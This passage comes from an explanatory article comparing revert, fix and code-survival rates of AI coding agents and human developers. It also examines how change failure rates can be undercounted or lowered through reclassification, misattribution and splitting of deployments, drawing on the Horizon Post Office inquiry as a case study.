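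Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a stricter procedure for matching a fix to the change it repaired. For each merged pull request, they looked for a later one in the same repository that the dataset classed as a fix and that edited at least one of the same files. They ignored files that nearly every change touches, such as changelogs. They found candidate fixes for 22.9% of agent merges. Two of the researchers then read a sample of 50 pairs and judged whether the later change repaired the earlier one. They agreed on 45. They used Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, to classify the remaining 4,716 pairs, including those for human merges. When one of the researchers rechecked a sample of its classifications, 27 of the 30 fixes it had identified were correct in both the agent group and the human group.

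Only 4.5% of agent merges had a verified fix, about a fifth of those with a candidate fix. Any method that matches changes by file alone, as Kraishan's does, may therefore overcount fixes.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent and human merges from the same period, ending on 28 June 2025. Of 2,012 agent merges, 74 (3.68%) were followed by a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34%). Within the 218 repositories that had both, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the true odds could be only slightly higher or more than double. Codex's 5.5% comes from a longer period, and the researchers deliberately don't compare it with the human figure.

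The samples also differ in which repositories they include. Kraishan required more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues required at least 500. That is one reason Kraishan followed almost nine times as many Codex changes. Kraishan's human changes all came from 810 repositories where agents were also active, but only 29% of the agents' pull requests came from those repositories. The rest came from about 2,000 others, with no human changes for comparison. Part of the difference between Codex and people could therefore come from the projects, since some may revert readily while others may prefer to patch.

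The two results are still compatible. Codex's revert rate could be low because few of its changes were faulty (a low d) or because people seldom undid the faulty ones (a low u). The fix rates make it less plausible that a low d is the only reason. In Kraishan's data, the files that Codex had changed also received slightly more later commits than the files people had changed, although the difference was negligible in size. Developers evidently kept changing Codex's code, but rarely by reverting it. Many of those commits could have added features, so they are only weak evidence of repair.

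None of this shows that anyone avoided reverts to make Codex look good. Neither study examined why developers chose one remedy over another, and there is no sign that the projects judged anybody by a revert rate. A simpler explanation is that patching takes less effort when a maintainer can describe a bug to an agent in one sentence and get a repair within the hour, so people do more of it. The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to agents' work. For Codex the share was 59.2%, and people opened most of the others. But we can't tell from the agent's name on a pull request who noticed the fault or asked for the repair.

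Fix counts also miss some repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues acknowledge that theirs omit repairs made in a different file, repairs that took longer than 30 days, and repairs inside a change that nobody classed as a fix, so they treat their rates as minimums. Both studies would miss the silent rewrite in the shop example.

To measure what revert counts miss, a researcher would have to record whether developers reverted, fixed or rewrote each change in a single set. The researcher could then identify agents with few reverts but many fixes, and projects that shifted from reverts to fixes or rewrites after a manager began watching the revert rate.

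### How can people's revert rate be both 1.6% and 11.5%?

The revert rate also depends heavily on how it is defined. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories for traces of coding agents. They report that 1.1% of Claude Code's commits were reverted, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. The rates were 0.17% for Aider, an open-source agent, and 0.90% for humans. For OpenHands, also open source, they were 1.38% and 1.03%. Kraishan's human rate is about seven times 1.6%, the highest human rate in this study.

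The rate for people differs sevenfold between the two studies. Claude Code shows a similar gap, with 10.5% in Kraishan's study and 1.1% in the census, so most of the difference must come from how the researchers selected and counted changes, not from how careful people were.

One difference is that Khosravani and Mockus counted commits, while Kraishan counted pull requests, which often contain several commits. If each commit had an independent 1.6% chance of a revert, a pull request with two commits would have a 3.2% chance of at least one. It would take seven or eight commits to reach 11.5%. The human pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues collected had a median of two commits, so the difference in units probably explains only part of the gap.

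Kraishan's matching rule could explain much more, because it counts any apparent revert that touches the same file. Suppose 1% of a project's commits are reverts and ten commits touch a file over 90 days. The chance that at least one of the ten is a revert is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Pull requests that mainly changed that file shortly before would then have a "revert rate" of about 10%, even if none of them had a problem.

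The matching rule could inflate all of the revert rates without explaining why they differ. If later activity explained the differences, agents whose files saw little of it should have low revert rates. Copilot's files had the least later activity of any group in Kraishan's study, but its revert rate was slightly above the human one. Codex's files had as much later activity as those that people had changed, but half the reverts. Checking a few hundred of the flagged commits by hand would show how many reverts were real.

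The census may also undercount reverts. Khosravani and Mockus say that 15–46% of the commits made after their observation window are missing from the archive, which is slow to add recent work, so any reverts among them go uncounted. They argue that this affects agents and people alike and so doesn't bias the comparison, which is reasonable as long as people revert agents' code about as quickly as their own. They don't say how they matched reverts to the original commits or how long they followed each commit, so nobody can recalculate Kraishan's figure using their method from the paper alone.

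The projects also differed. The census includes repositories of every size, while Kraishan's were fairly popular. A developer working alone on a small project may overwrite a mistake, whereas a team with many contributors has more reason to formally revert it.

We therefore learn little from the absolute level of a revert rate until we know how the researchers counted. Comparisons within one study are safer, but we can't use the census to check Kraishan's most striking comparison, because it captures so little of Codex's work. AIDev contains 814,522 pull requests by Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus could attribute only 843 commits in the commit archive to it. They explain that projects often merge Codex's work by squashing a whole pull request into a single commit, which removes the agent's name from the record. Claude Code shows the reverse pattern, with 850,157 commits and only 5,137 pull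 requests.

The kind of work also differs between pull requests and commits. New features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but 21% of its classified commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. Two studies of Devin may therefore cover quite different work, and a failed feature is probably easier to revert than a failed fix.

Khosravani and Mockus also tried to trace defects that people had fixed without a revert. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. This happened less often than the agents' share of all commits would predict, about a third as often for Claude Code and a little over half as often for Aider. This seems to contradict the higher fix rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for agents, but the test covers only fixes by people, and in the AIDev data agents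 opened most of the fixes to their own work. Khosravani and Mockus also call it the weakest of their quality measures, because so many commits are missing from the archive that the previous commit recorded there is often not the actual previous commit.

### Following individual lines

Another approach is to ignore labels and measure how long each line of code lasts. If someone silently rewrites the delivery calculation, no revert or fix appears in the record, but the old lines disappear. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from AIDev pull requests until somebody changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. It reports the result as a hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means that, at any moment, a surviving line by an agent is 20% less likely to be modified than a surviving line by a person in the same repository.

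They found a ratio of 0.83, so agents' code lasted somewhat longer. The difference was significant when every pull request counted equally, but not when every line did. To show why the weighting matters, they give an example in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each that nobody touches. The share of code modified is then 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does.

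In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same three researchers ran 88 versions of the analysis to test how much such choices matter in general. They varied how they tracked lines, what counted as a modification, which unit they counted, and whether they compared code within or across repositories. They separated Devin, which its maker markets as an autonomous engineer, from the four agents that developers supervise more closely.

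The supervised agents' code was estimated to last longer than human code in 42 of 44 versions of the analysis. The difference was significant in 24 of those, and human code lasted significantly longer in only one version. Rahman and colleagues found less agreement between versions when they shuffled the agent and human labels at random. But Copilot accounts for most of the agreement. When the agents are analysed separately, only Copilot's confidence interval excludes the possibility of no difference.

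For Devin, a single choice of method could move the estimated hazard ratio across repositories from below 1 to above it. The ratio was 0.90 when counted by line, 1.19 by pull request and 1.56 by block of adjacent lines. One pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and people had modified few of them, so Devin's code looked durable when every line counted equally. Requiring at least eight months of follow-up removed that pull request from the sample and raised the line-based ratio from 0.90 to 1.70.

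The treatment of statistical uncertainty mattered most. One commit can reformat thousands of lines, so lines in the same repository tend to change together. Treating every line as independent gives 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories in which Devin's code was replaced significantly sooner than human code. Allowing for the dependence leaves only three, no more than random labels would produce. Within repositories, none of the 22 comparisons showed a difference. However, only 31 repositories contained code by both Devin and people, so the analysis could have missed any difference smaller than roughly threefold, in either direction.

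Rahman and colleagues also applied the designs of five earlier studies to their own data, as closely as they could. Kraishan had reported that some agents' files needed less later work than others, relative to the size of the change. That difference disappeared when Rahman and colleagues compared agents with people in the same repositories. They did not repeat Kraishan's revert comparison, so we don't know whether Codex's low revert rate would hold under the same comparison. They couldn't properly repeat the work of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues because their own data record any modification rather than verified fixes.

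Measuring code survival catches silent rewrites, but it also counts every ordinary improvement as a loss. After correcting for labelling errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the commits that modified the code repaired a defect, with similar shares for agents' code and people's. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement, partly because they treated the word "fix" in a message as evidence of a repair. One commit with that word in its title restyled 128 lines that Devin had written, to satisfy an automated check, and two of the researchers' three AI classifiers didn't label it a defect repair. A manager who counts fixes forward by searching commit messages would have the same problem.

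### Who repairs the agents' code?

Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code. This is compatible with the finding that agents opened 69.6% of the fixes to their own work, because the two percentages describe different activities. Most later commits extend or adapt code, and people still do most of that work. Verified fixes within 30 days are a small, early part of the total. In both studies, when an agent returned to agents' code, it was nearly always the one that had written it.

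The human share may also be too high. Rahman and colleagues mainly used the commit's author to identify who had modified a line. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues note that Codex's commits carry the developer's own login, and that fewer than 2% have any mark of the agent. Rahman and colleagues therefore probably counted much of Codex's repair work as human. When they also counted commits that named an agent as co-author, the human share fell to 83.7%, but that method would still miss Codex's unmarked commits.

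Agents sometimes change their own code soon after it merges for reasons other than repair. Devin's later changes to its own lines came a median of 2.8 days after the merge, compared with 42 days for Copilot. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of Devin's changes and judged that seven continued the same feature or fix and seven more were the next step in a series of similar pull requests. In a company, some of those follow-ups would be planned work and others would be fixes forward. The rework rate can't separate them unless someone records the reason for each change.

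### Newer agents

The agents in AIDev all date from before August 2025. Kraishan warns that the results may not apply to later versions, and following the same code for longer doesn't solve that problem. The census has slightly newer revert figures, based on an archive that runs to October 2025, though its counts of agent activity continue to April 2026.

The most recent survival data come from Xia and Miller, whose work Rahman and colleagues describe. They followed every line added in 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Agents' lines disappeared at about the same rate as people's (hazard ratio 1.11, not statistically significant). For modifications that fixed defects, the ratio was 1.49, consistent with the higher fix rate in AIDev. When Rahman and colleagues tried the same design on their older data, they got 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with labels from AI models, neither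 of which was significant. Xia and Miller's labels matched human judgement much better than those keyword rules did, so their 1.49 deserves more weight than the 0.68. But Xia and Miller pooled all agents, so we can't tell from their results whether Codex's successors still have few reverts and many fixes.

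## How do failures go unrecorded?

Fixing forward doesn't lower the change failure rate as long as somebody records the failure. But a failure can go uncounted at any step from noticing it to linking it to a deployment, and a team that wants a lower rate can encourage this. Engineers also have good reasons for most of the practices that leave failures uncounted, so these practices alone rarely prove gaming.

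A British public inquiry has published documents with examples of each step. They concern Horizon, the accounting system that ICL Pathway, now part of Fujitsu, built for the Post Office. According to LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*, between 1999 and 2015 courts wrongfully convicted hundreds of subpostmasters, the people who ran local branches, of stealing after Horizon made it look as if money was missing. The documents are about a contract and those convictions, and nobody in them is trying to lower a change failure rate, but they record how a supplier and its customer handled software faults when money depended on the outcome.

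### Nobody notices

Monitoring software usually alerts an engineer when a measurement crosses a threshold. Suppose the online shop's alarm goes off when more than 1% of checkouts fail in a ten-minute period, and 2% of its orders use gift cards. If the engineers raise the threshold to 5%, a fault that blocks every gift-card order won't set off the alarm. They may have raised it because the alarm went off three nights a week when nothing was wrong and people had begun to ignore it. Teams often keep alert settings in a file whose history shows who changed the threshold and when. Even without an alarm, customers who can't pay will write to the support desk.

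Reducing logging has a similar effect. If the shop stops storing detailed checkout logs, it saves money and holds less personal data, but its engineers lose the record they would search after a complaint. The volume of stored logs will drop suddenly, without a matching drop in orders.

Code can also catch an error and discard it. If the delivery calculation crashes, the checkout might charge a standard £4 and carry on. This is often sensible, because the shop keeps taking orders. But unless the code counts how often it falls back on the £4, the engineers may not learn for months that the calculation is broken. The evidence is in the code and in delivery income that doesn't match the orders.

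Horizon had a fault of this kind in 1999. At the end of each day, a program called the harvester collected each branch's transactions, checked them and passed them to the Post Office's central system. Dicks (1999), a director at ICL Pathway, explains in *Acceptance Proposal for Acceptance Incident 376* that the harvester deliberately left out incomplete records. These records were of real transactions, although it is reasonable for a program to reject malformed data. The trace was a mismatch, described in the Post Office's own *Report on Acceptance Incident Number 376* (1999), between the account that the central system derived from the transactions and the account that the branch had produced. ICL Pathway responded by checking the event logs routinely and telling the Post Office each day about any records the harvester had dropped.

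### Nobody reports

Small obstacles can put people off reporting failures they notice. An engineer who can repair a fault in ten minutes may not bother to open an incident if that means filling in a form with 25 questions, even if all of them would help someone investigate a serious outage. If the form is the problem, recorded incidents will fall soon after the team introduces it, but complaints to the support desk won't.

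Blame discourages people from reporting failures more gradually. An engineer whose manager criticised her in front of colleagues over the last incident she opened may fix the next problem without opening one. The manager may only have wanted to know what went wrong, which normally involves asking who made the change. The likely sign is that one person or team stops opening incidents while their hurried fixes keep appearing in the code.

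A team can also close reports before anyone has dealt with them. Many teams close a ticket automatically if the person who filed it hasn't replied for two weeks, because otherwise nobody can tell which of 900 open tickets still matter. But some of those people stopped replying because nobody helped them. If the team is closing tickets too early, customers will reopen them or file the same problem again. A burst of closures on the last day of a quarter is also worth investigating.

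ICL Pathway, the supplier of the Horizon system, held most of the reports. In its closing submissions on the system's early years, the Post Office told the inquiry that in mid-1999 it could not see ICL Pathway's internal defect records or the full records of the helpdesk that branches called. It had an extract with 14 entries, which its witness Jeremy Folkes considered neither credible nor accurate. The Post Office had asked that June for information on every helpdesk call since the start of a particular software release. ICL Pathway explained in its *Acceptance Proposal* (1999), which was about a different incident, that there would have been a considerable volume of data and that it would have been hard to analyse. The company thought planned online access would serve the Post Office better.

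That could well be true, since a national helpdesk takes many calls unrelated to software faults. But a customer who sees only a supplier's selection cannot check the supplier's count. The Post Office also had reason to argue that it had known little, because the inquiry was examining its conduct too. A former ICL Pathway director gave its account some support. He had written in his witness statement that the Post Office had access to the defect records, but under questioning he agreed that he had no evidence of routine access. He still believed that ICL Pathway had shared the records related to acceptance incidents, the faults that the two companies discussed before the national roll-out.

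The same submissions describe a task force that ICL Pathway set up in August 1998 to reduce the number of open defect records in its point-of-sale software to a manageable level. Staff had been raising defects faster than the team could clear them. A smaller backlog was a legitimate aim, but the number of open records didn't distinguish faults the team had repaired from records it had just closed.

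### Somebody classes it as less serious

Koponen (2022), in *DORA change failure rate*, points out that DORA's survey question doesn't define "degraded service", so a team can always lower its rate by interpreting the phrase so that fewer deployments count as failures. Koponen works for Swarmia, which sells engineering metrics, and warns of this without giving an example of a team that did it.

Suppose the online shop makes 200 deployments in a quarter, and 20 of them each cause one incident that needs an urgent repair. By DORA's definition, all 20 deployments failed. The shop could still count them in three ways:

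| What customers experienced | Incidents | Counts any urgent repair | Counts only blocked orders and wrong charges | Counts only a complete outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can order | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Some customers can't order | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Customers pay the wrong amount | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pages load very slowly | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A feature fails, but customers can work around it | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
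| **Recorded failures** | **20** | **20** | **9** | **2** |
| **Change failure rate** | | **10%** | **4.5%** | **1%** |

The same incidents produce rates that vary tenfold, depending on the definition. A company might have a good reason to use a narrow one, for example if it reserves the word "incident" for problems worth waking someone up for. It can still compare quarters as long as the definition stays the same. But if failures double to 40 in the same proportions and the company switches from the broadest definition to the middle one, it will record 18 failures and its rate will fall from 10% to 9%. The switch can be traced through the date on which somebody edited the definition.

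An engineer can also keep an incident out of the failure count by reporting a low estimate of its impact, without changing the definition of a failure. If an incident counts only when it affects more than 500 customers, and the engineer on duty thinks it affected between 400 and 700, she can write 450. She may believe that number, since early estimates are rough, and people seldom go back to correct them. A single low estimate isn't evidence of gaming, but many incidents recorded just below 500 would be suspicious.

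A team can also label a hotfix as planned work. The shop might add the gift-card repair to Thursday's scheduled release, which avoids an extra deployment and may be safer than rushing. But if customers are paying twice in the meantime, the repair is urgent regardless of the schedule. If timestamps show that somebody created a "planned" task an hour after the first complaint and finished it the same afternoon, the work was probably unplanned.

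A broad definition of an incident can make some failures harder to leave unrecorded. Fujitsu's *Live Defect Management on POA Vol 7* (2021), a set of training slides, quotes the Horizon contract's definition of an incident as "any perceived abnormal or undesirable occurrence relating to the Services". That is hard to interpret narrowly, but in the slides Fujitsu also asks staff to share the incidents that the Post Office needs to be aware of, so someone still has to decide which those are. Fujitsu's 2006 procedure for major incidents covered any series of connected, less severe incidents with a significant combined effect, so staff couldn't avoid the category by recording one large failure as five small ones.

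### The dispute over incident 376

The missing Horizon transactions became acceptance incident 376, and in the summer of 1999 the Post Office and ICL Pathway disagreed about its severity. Under an earlier contract, the *Pathway Authorities' Agreement*, a deficiency was high severity if the system failed a criterion that the specification called essential, and medium if the criterion was only highly desirable. Minutes published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) record that both sides also agreed to judge each incident by its effect on the business with every branch using the system. This mattered because the pilot had covered only about 200 branches, where even a serious fault might look like a few odd cases.

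On 13 August 1999 Baines (1999), who worked on the Horizon contract for the Post Office, sent its lawyers a list of four incidents that were still disputed and that the Post Office rated high. Besides incident 376, the list included inadequate training and screen freezes that forced staff to restart their machines. Three days earlier the Post Office had refused to lower the rating of the training incident, in a letter that appears in the inquiry's *Collection of Acceptance Incident Forms for various incidents* (1999). It accepted that ICL Pathway had met many of the criteria, but objected that the training still relied on the Post Office's own staff.

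In September, Dicks asked an independent expert to support a medium rating for incident 376. He argued mainly that ICL Pathway had fixed most of the known causes and had proposed extra checks that would confirm the accounts were complete. The Post Office had called the repair plan immature and objected to waiting until March 2000 for some of the checks. Dicks now offered them by the end of December.

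The two companies disagreed partly because Dicks was arguing about how much risk remained after the repairs, while the Post Office was also concerned about what the fault had shown about the system. Engineers can disagree in the same way over an ordinary outage. One rates it low severity because the service is healthy again, and another rates it high because nobody could place an order for an hour. Both ratings are honest unless the rules specify whether severity measures the current state of the service or the harm the outage caused.

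ICL Pathway tried to reclassify a software failure, but it did so openly, in writing, to an outside expert. The fault also stayed on the record, because a further agreement on 24 September still listed incident 376 and the two companies introduced a period of integrity checks. Few engineering teams have a second party who can object to a severity rating. If the team that caused a failure also rates it, a similar disagreement may never get written down.

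### How accurate are labels that nobody is gaming?

Labels are often wrong even when nobody has anything to gain from mislabelling. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (Herzig, Just and Zeller, 2013) compared the labels on 7,401 resolved issue reports from five open-source Java projects with the work developers had done to resolve each issue. Of the reports labelled as bugs, 33.8% had instead led to new features, improvements, documentation changes and other work that didn't correct faulty code.

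One researcher classified every report using written rules. A second reclassified the 3,093 reports that the first considered mislabelled, without seeing the first researcher's new labels. They disagreed on 340, or about 11%, and settled those together. Nobody rechecked the labels that the first researcher had accepted, so the true error rate could be higher.

Mistakes in the other direction were rare, with bugs making up only 2.8% of feature requests and 2.3% of improvement requests. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) found the same imbalance in a larger set of projects. It checked 11,295 issues that were labeled as bugs and referenced by commits. In the median project, 42.3% of these issues weren't bugs, whereas the paper estimated that only about 2.4% of real bugs had other labels.

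When nobody is trying to keep the bug count low, labeling errors mostly inflate it. Herzig and colleagues suspect this happens because users regard every problem as a bug, many trackers label issues as bugs by default, and developers have little reason to correct the label after fixing the problem.

This makes relabelling harder to recognise. Suppose a team has 100 open reports labelled as bugs, and its manager starts watching the number. If the team honestly corrects every label, the count could drop to about 66. From the total alone, the manager couldn't distinguish this from a team that had hidden 34 real bugs. An honest clean-up should also relabel a few feature requests as bugs, but with error rates of 2% or 3% there may be too few to notice, so someone would have to read the reports to tell the difference.

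Mislabelled bug reports also distort comparisons between teams. The share of bug reports that weren't bugs ranged from 24.9% in one project to 40.8% in another. If each project had 100 reported bugs, the first would have about 75 actual bugs and the second about 59. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021) notes that later studies question how much mislabelling harms software that predicts where bugs will occur, partly because the errors may not be random. Non-random errors are worse for a manager who ranks teams by bug count, because they don't average out.

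Herzig and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that companies may label issues more accurately than open-source projects because companies have stricter rules and use measurements and targets. Campbell would predict the opposite. Both effects could occur in the same company, since a manager who watches the labels gives people a reason to label clear cases carefully but decide doubtful ones in their own favor.

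These error rates can't be applied directly to change failure rates, because both studies looked at whether a report described a bug, while a change failure rate depends on whether a deployment needed urgent repair. A serious outage probably gets more careful attention than a routine report. But rating severity means estimating how many people a fault affected and how badly, which is probably harder than telling a bug from a feature request.

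### Nobody links it to the change

Even a correctly classed incident won't count against a deployment if somebody attributes it to another cause. Koponen recommends leaving out incidents with external causes, such as an outage at a cloud provider. The metric is supposed to show a team when it is moving too fast, and engineers will stop taking it seriously if it rises for reasons they couldn't control.

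But causes often overlap. Suppose the shop's payment supplier is unavailable for two minutes, as happens most months. Normally the checkout waits and retries, and customers barely notice. Last week a developer accidentally removed the retry, so this time 80 orders fail. An engineer can truthfully record "supplier outage", and the deployment that removed the retry will count as a success. One clue that the deployment contributed is that the same outage used to do no harm. Another is if the shop ends the problem by changing its own code.

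Failures can also go unrecorded when engineers blame them on configuration changes. Many teams can change a setting, such as the maximum size of an order, without deploying new code. If a bad setting causes an outage, the engineers can reasonably leave it out of a rate that counts failed deployments. But an engineer can also blame a setting that was safe until last week's code made it unsafe. The settings history will show whether anybody changed one just before the outage. The same question about the real cause arises on a larger scale when companies attribute outages to something other than their AI tools.

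A failure can also go unrecorded because support staff blame it on the user. Fujitsu's *A checklist guide for Peak stack owners* (2022), written for Horizon's support staff, lists the codes they can use to close an incident, including "User error", "No fault in product" and "Insufficient evidence". Any support desk needs such codes, because users do make mistakes. Reviewers can also use the codes to look for deployment failures that were blamed on users. If 30 customers make the same mistake in the week after a deployment and nobody made it the week before, the deployment is the more likely cause.

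The Post Office's Horizon system shows how much harm this kind of attribution can do. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report*, a former executive, Ismay, told the inquiry that if nobody could find a system error behind an unexplained branch loss, the Post Office assumed that the subpostmaster had stolen the money or made a mistake. Ismay admitted that when somebody questioned whether computer problems had caused an incident at one branch, he investigated only by asking the IT department and Fujitsu's staff whether the concern had any basis.

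Some losses presumably came from mistakes at the counter. But under this rule, the subpostmaster was blamed for any software fault that the investigators failed to find. Weaker investigations therefore made Horizon appear more reliable. A software team that closes every unexplained incident as user error will lower its recorded failure rate in the same way.

An incident's recorded date can also keep a failure from being linked to the deployment that caused it. Suppose the shop attributes a failure to a deployment only if it occurs within seven days, as Alenezi proposes. A fault begins on the sixth day, customers complain over the weekend, and an engineer opens the incident on the ninth day. If the tool uses the opening date, it won't count the failure against the deployment. The engineer may have just accepted the date that the form filled in, and the first complaint or error message will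 show when the fault began.

### Did penalties distort the Horizon records?

Fujitsu had a financial reason to keep some errors off the record. *Fourth Corporate Witness Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2024) confirms that Fujitsu owed the Post Office compensation when parts of its service fell below agreed levels. It also owed charges for individual data errors, which by late 2002 were £150 for a transaction error discovered after Fujitsu had sent the record to the Post Office and £100 for one discovered before. Fujitsu owed nothing if it corrected the error within five working days of its occurrence.

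Fujitsu ran the daily checks that found most of these errors, wrote the reports that triggered the charges, and calculated what it owed. The Post Office could also report errors and had to agree to the amounts. The five-day limit encouraged quick repairs, but it also gave Fujitsu a reason to record errors as occurring later than they did.

Patterson also gives examples of Fujitsu recording its own faults and paying for them. A report for February 2010 lists a charge of £126.50 under the description "system bug caused duplicate transactions". After tens of thousands of debit-card and phone top-up transactions failed one day in 2006, Fujitsu issued a credit of £162,760. These examples show that penalties existed and that Fujitsu sometimes reported faults that cost it money, but not that the penalties led anyone to relabel a fault. Patterson is a Fujitsu director who relied on company documents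 rather than first-hand knowledge, and we can't infer from recorded errors how many went unrecorded.

In the 1999 dispute, the larger sums probably depended on the roll-out. Computer Weekly reports that payments for Horizon were conditional on reaching agreed levels of roll-out, and that acceptance incidents were problems that might interfere with this. ICL Pathway therefore had a commercial reason to want incident 376 rated medium. That is a good reason to check its arguments carefully, but it doesn't prove bad faith.

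## How does splitting changes lower the failure rate?

A team that records every failure can still lower its change failure rate by deploying more often. The rate is failures divided by deployments, so it falls whenever deployments grow faster than failures. Customers may or may not benefit from the extra deployments.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the online shop merges 20 changes a week, and each has a 4% chance of causing a failure, whatever happens to the others. A deployment succeeds only if every change in it is sound. If p is the chance that one change is faulty and n is the number of changes in a deployment, then

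chance that the deployment fails = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For five changes this is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%. The shop can release the same week's work in several ways:

| Deployments a week | Changes in each | Change failure rate | Failed deployments a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 55.8% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 5 | 18.5% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 1 | 4% | 0.80 |
| 20, plus 20 that change nothing | 1 or none | 2% | 0.80 |

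In every row, the developers write an average of 0.8 faulty changes a week. Moving from four deployments to 20 cuts the failure rate by more than three-quarters. The number of failed deployments rises slightly, though, because two faulty changes count as one failure if they ship together and as two if they ship separately.

The 20 extra deployments in the last row are padding and might only redeploy the current version. They halve the failure rate without benefiting customers.

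Alenezi uses a similar formula, 1 − exp(−qēn), where ē is the average number of undetected defects in a change and q is the chance that a defect causes trouble at once. Both curves flatten as deployments get larger, so in the shop's case, going from two changes per deployment to one nearly halves the rate, but going from 20 to 10 lowers it by only 40%. In Alenezi's simulation, AI agents lower one team's failure rate mostly through smaller, more frequent deployments.

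Real changes aren't fully independent. A developer who misunderstands gift cards may make the same mistake in three changes. This counts as one failure if the changes ship together and up to three if they ship separately, so splitting them lowers the rate by less than the formula predicts.

Some tools also count one incident as several failures if it spans several deployments, which can raise the rate for teams that deploy often. Sleuth's *Change failure rate*, a help page from a vendor of engineering metrics, gives the example of a team with 20 deployments and one incident that spanned two of them. Sleuth counts two failures, so the rate is 10% instead of 5%. A team that deploys several times a day is more likely to deploy during an open incident than a team that deploys weekly.

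### Cutting up a pull request

The revert rate is the share of merged changes that are later reverted, so a team can lower it by splitting its changes, without deploying more often. Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests in a quarter and reverts five, a rate of 5%. The next quarter it does the same amount of work but splits each pull request into four, which makes 400. If each of the five faults is in one part, and the team can revert that part alone, the rate drops to 5 in 400, or 1.25%. If the four parts depend on each other, the team has to revert all four to remove one fault, so it reverts 20 of 400 and the rate stays at 5%.

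So an even split lowers the revert rate only if the parts can be reverted separately. This also makes the split useful to engineers, because a revert then removes less working code. But a developer could also split the change unevenly, leaving the new delivery calculation in one pull request and putting a corrected comment, a renamed variable and tidier spacing into three others. The revert rate still falls to 1.25%, even though the risky part is almost as big as before.

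DORA's *Working in small batches* warns teams against splitting work into small pieces and then regrouping them before testing or release, because regrouping delays feedback. If the shop did this, its revert rate could fall by three-quarters while its change failure rate stayed the same, because each deployment would contain the same code as before.

### Why is this so hard to call gaming?

A team that splits its deployments is following standard advice, and its log remains accurate, unlike that of an engineer who files an outage as a routine bug. Harvey tells teams to make each change as small as possible, because small changes are easier to reason about, move through the delivery process and recover from. Google's *Canarying Releases* adds that smaller releases take less work to roll back. The UK Home Office's *Make small changes* (2023) gives its engineers much the same advice. A team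 may get these benefits even if it splits its work only to improve its figures.

Experienced organisations advise splitting changes, but the measurements behind that advice are more mixed. Small changes have their most obvious advantage in code review. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites two studies that found reviews more effective on smaller changes. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) tested splitting directly. In that experiment, 14 developers and students reviewed one pull request that mixed a new feature with a reorganisation of existing code, and another 14 reviewed the same changes as two pull requests. The second group raised fewer false alarms but found no more defects. With so few people and a program of only about 3,000 lines, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on defects.

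Smaller changes aren't always safer, either. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that each changed more than one file. Each additional file lowered the odds that a reviewer would comment on any given file by about 8.7%, so nine more files would cut those odds by more than half. Yet files in pull requests of around ten files were the least likely to need a bug fix later, and the risk was higher in very small and very large ones. The researchers suggest that a very small change may give reviewers too little context. Their measure of bugs is loose, though. More than half of the files were later involved in a bug fix, and many of those bugs may have been unrelated to the pull request.

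Evidence on speed is also mixed. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) cites one study that found shorter pull requests were reviewed faster. It also cites a study of 97,463 pull requests that couldn't establish that more changed lines meant a longer wait.

Purushothaman and Perry's *Towards Understanding Software Evolution* found that fewer than 4% of one-line changes to older telephone exchange software introduced an error. The paper counts a change as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same line. It also cites research in which the chance of failure rose with the number of lines added. But it notes that developers often skip reviews and tests for one-line changes because the risk seems small. A team that splits its work into tiny changes could therefore lose some of these checks.

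### Evidence from whole companies

The largest dataset comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. Its *Implementing technology change* uses data on more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. Firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher "change success rates" than firms with longer release cycles.

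The FCA's measure of success included the average number of incidents per change, so a firm that splits the same work into more changes will score better on that component even if it has just as many incidents. The measure also included the severity and duration of incidents and whether customers noticed them. Splitting doesn't automatically improve these, so the finding could still reflect a real benefit. The published result doesn't show how much each component contributed.

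The FCA's figures for major changes raise the same problem. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes, and firms attributed this to the changes' complexity and the difficulty of breaking them up. If a firm split a major change into five equal parts with the same total risk, each part would have a failure rate of about 0.8%, half the average for all changes, but the five together would be as likely to cause an incident as the original.

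Firms that described more of their development as DevOps, which usually favours frequent releases, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA considered its sample too small for a firm conclusion.

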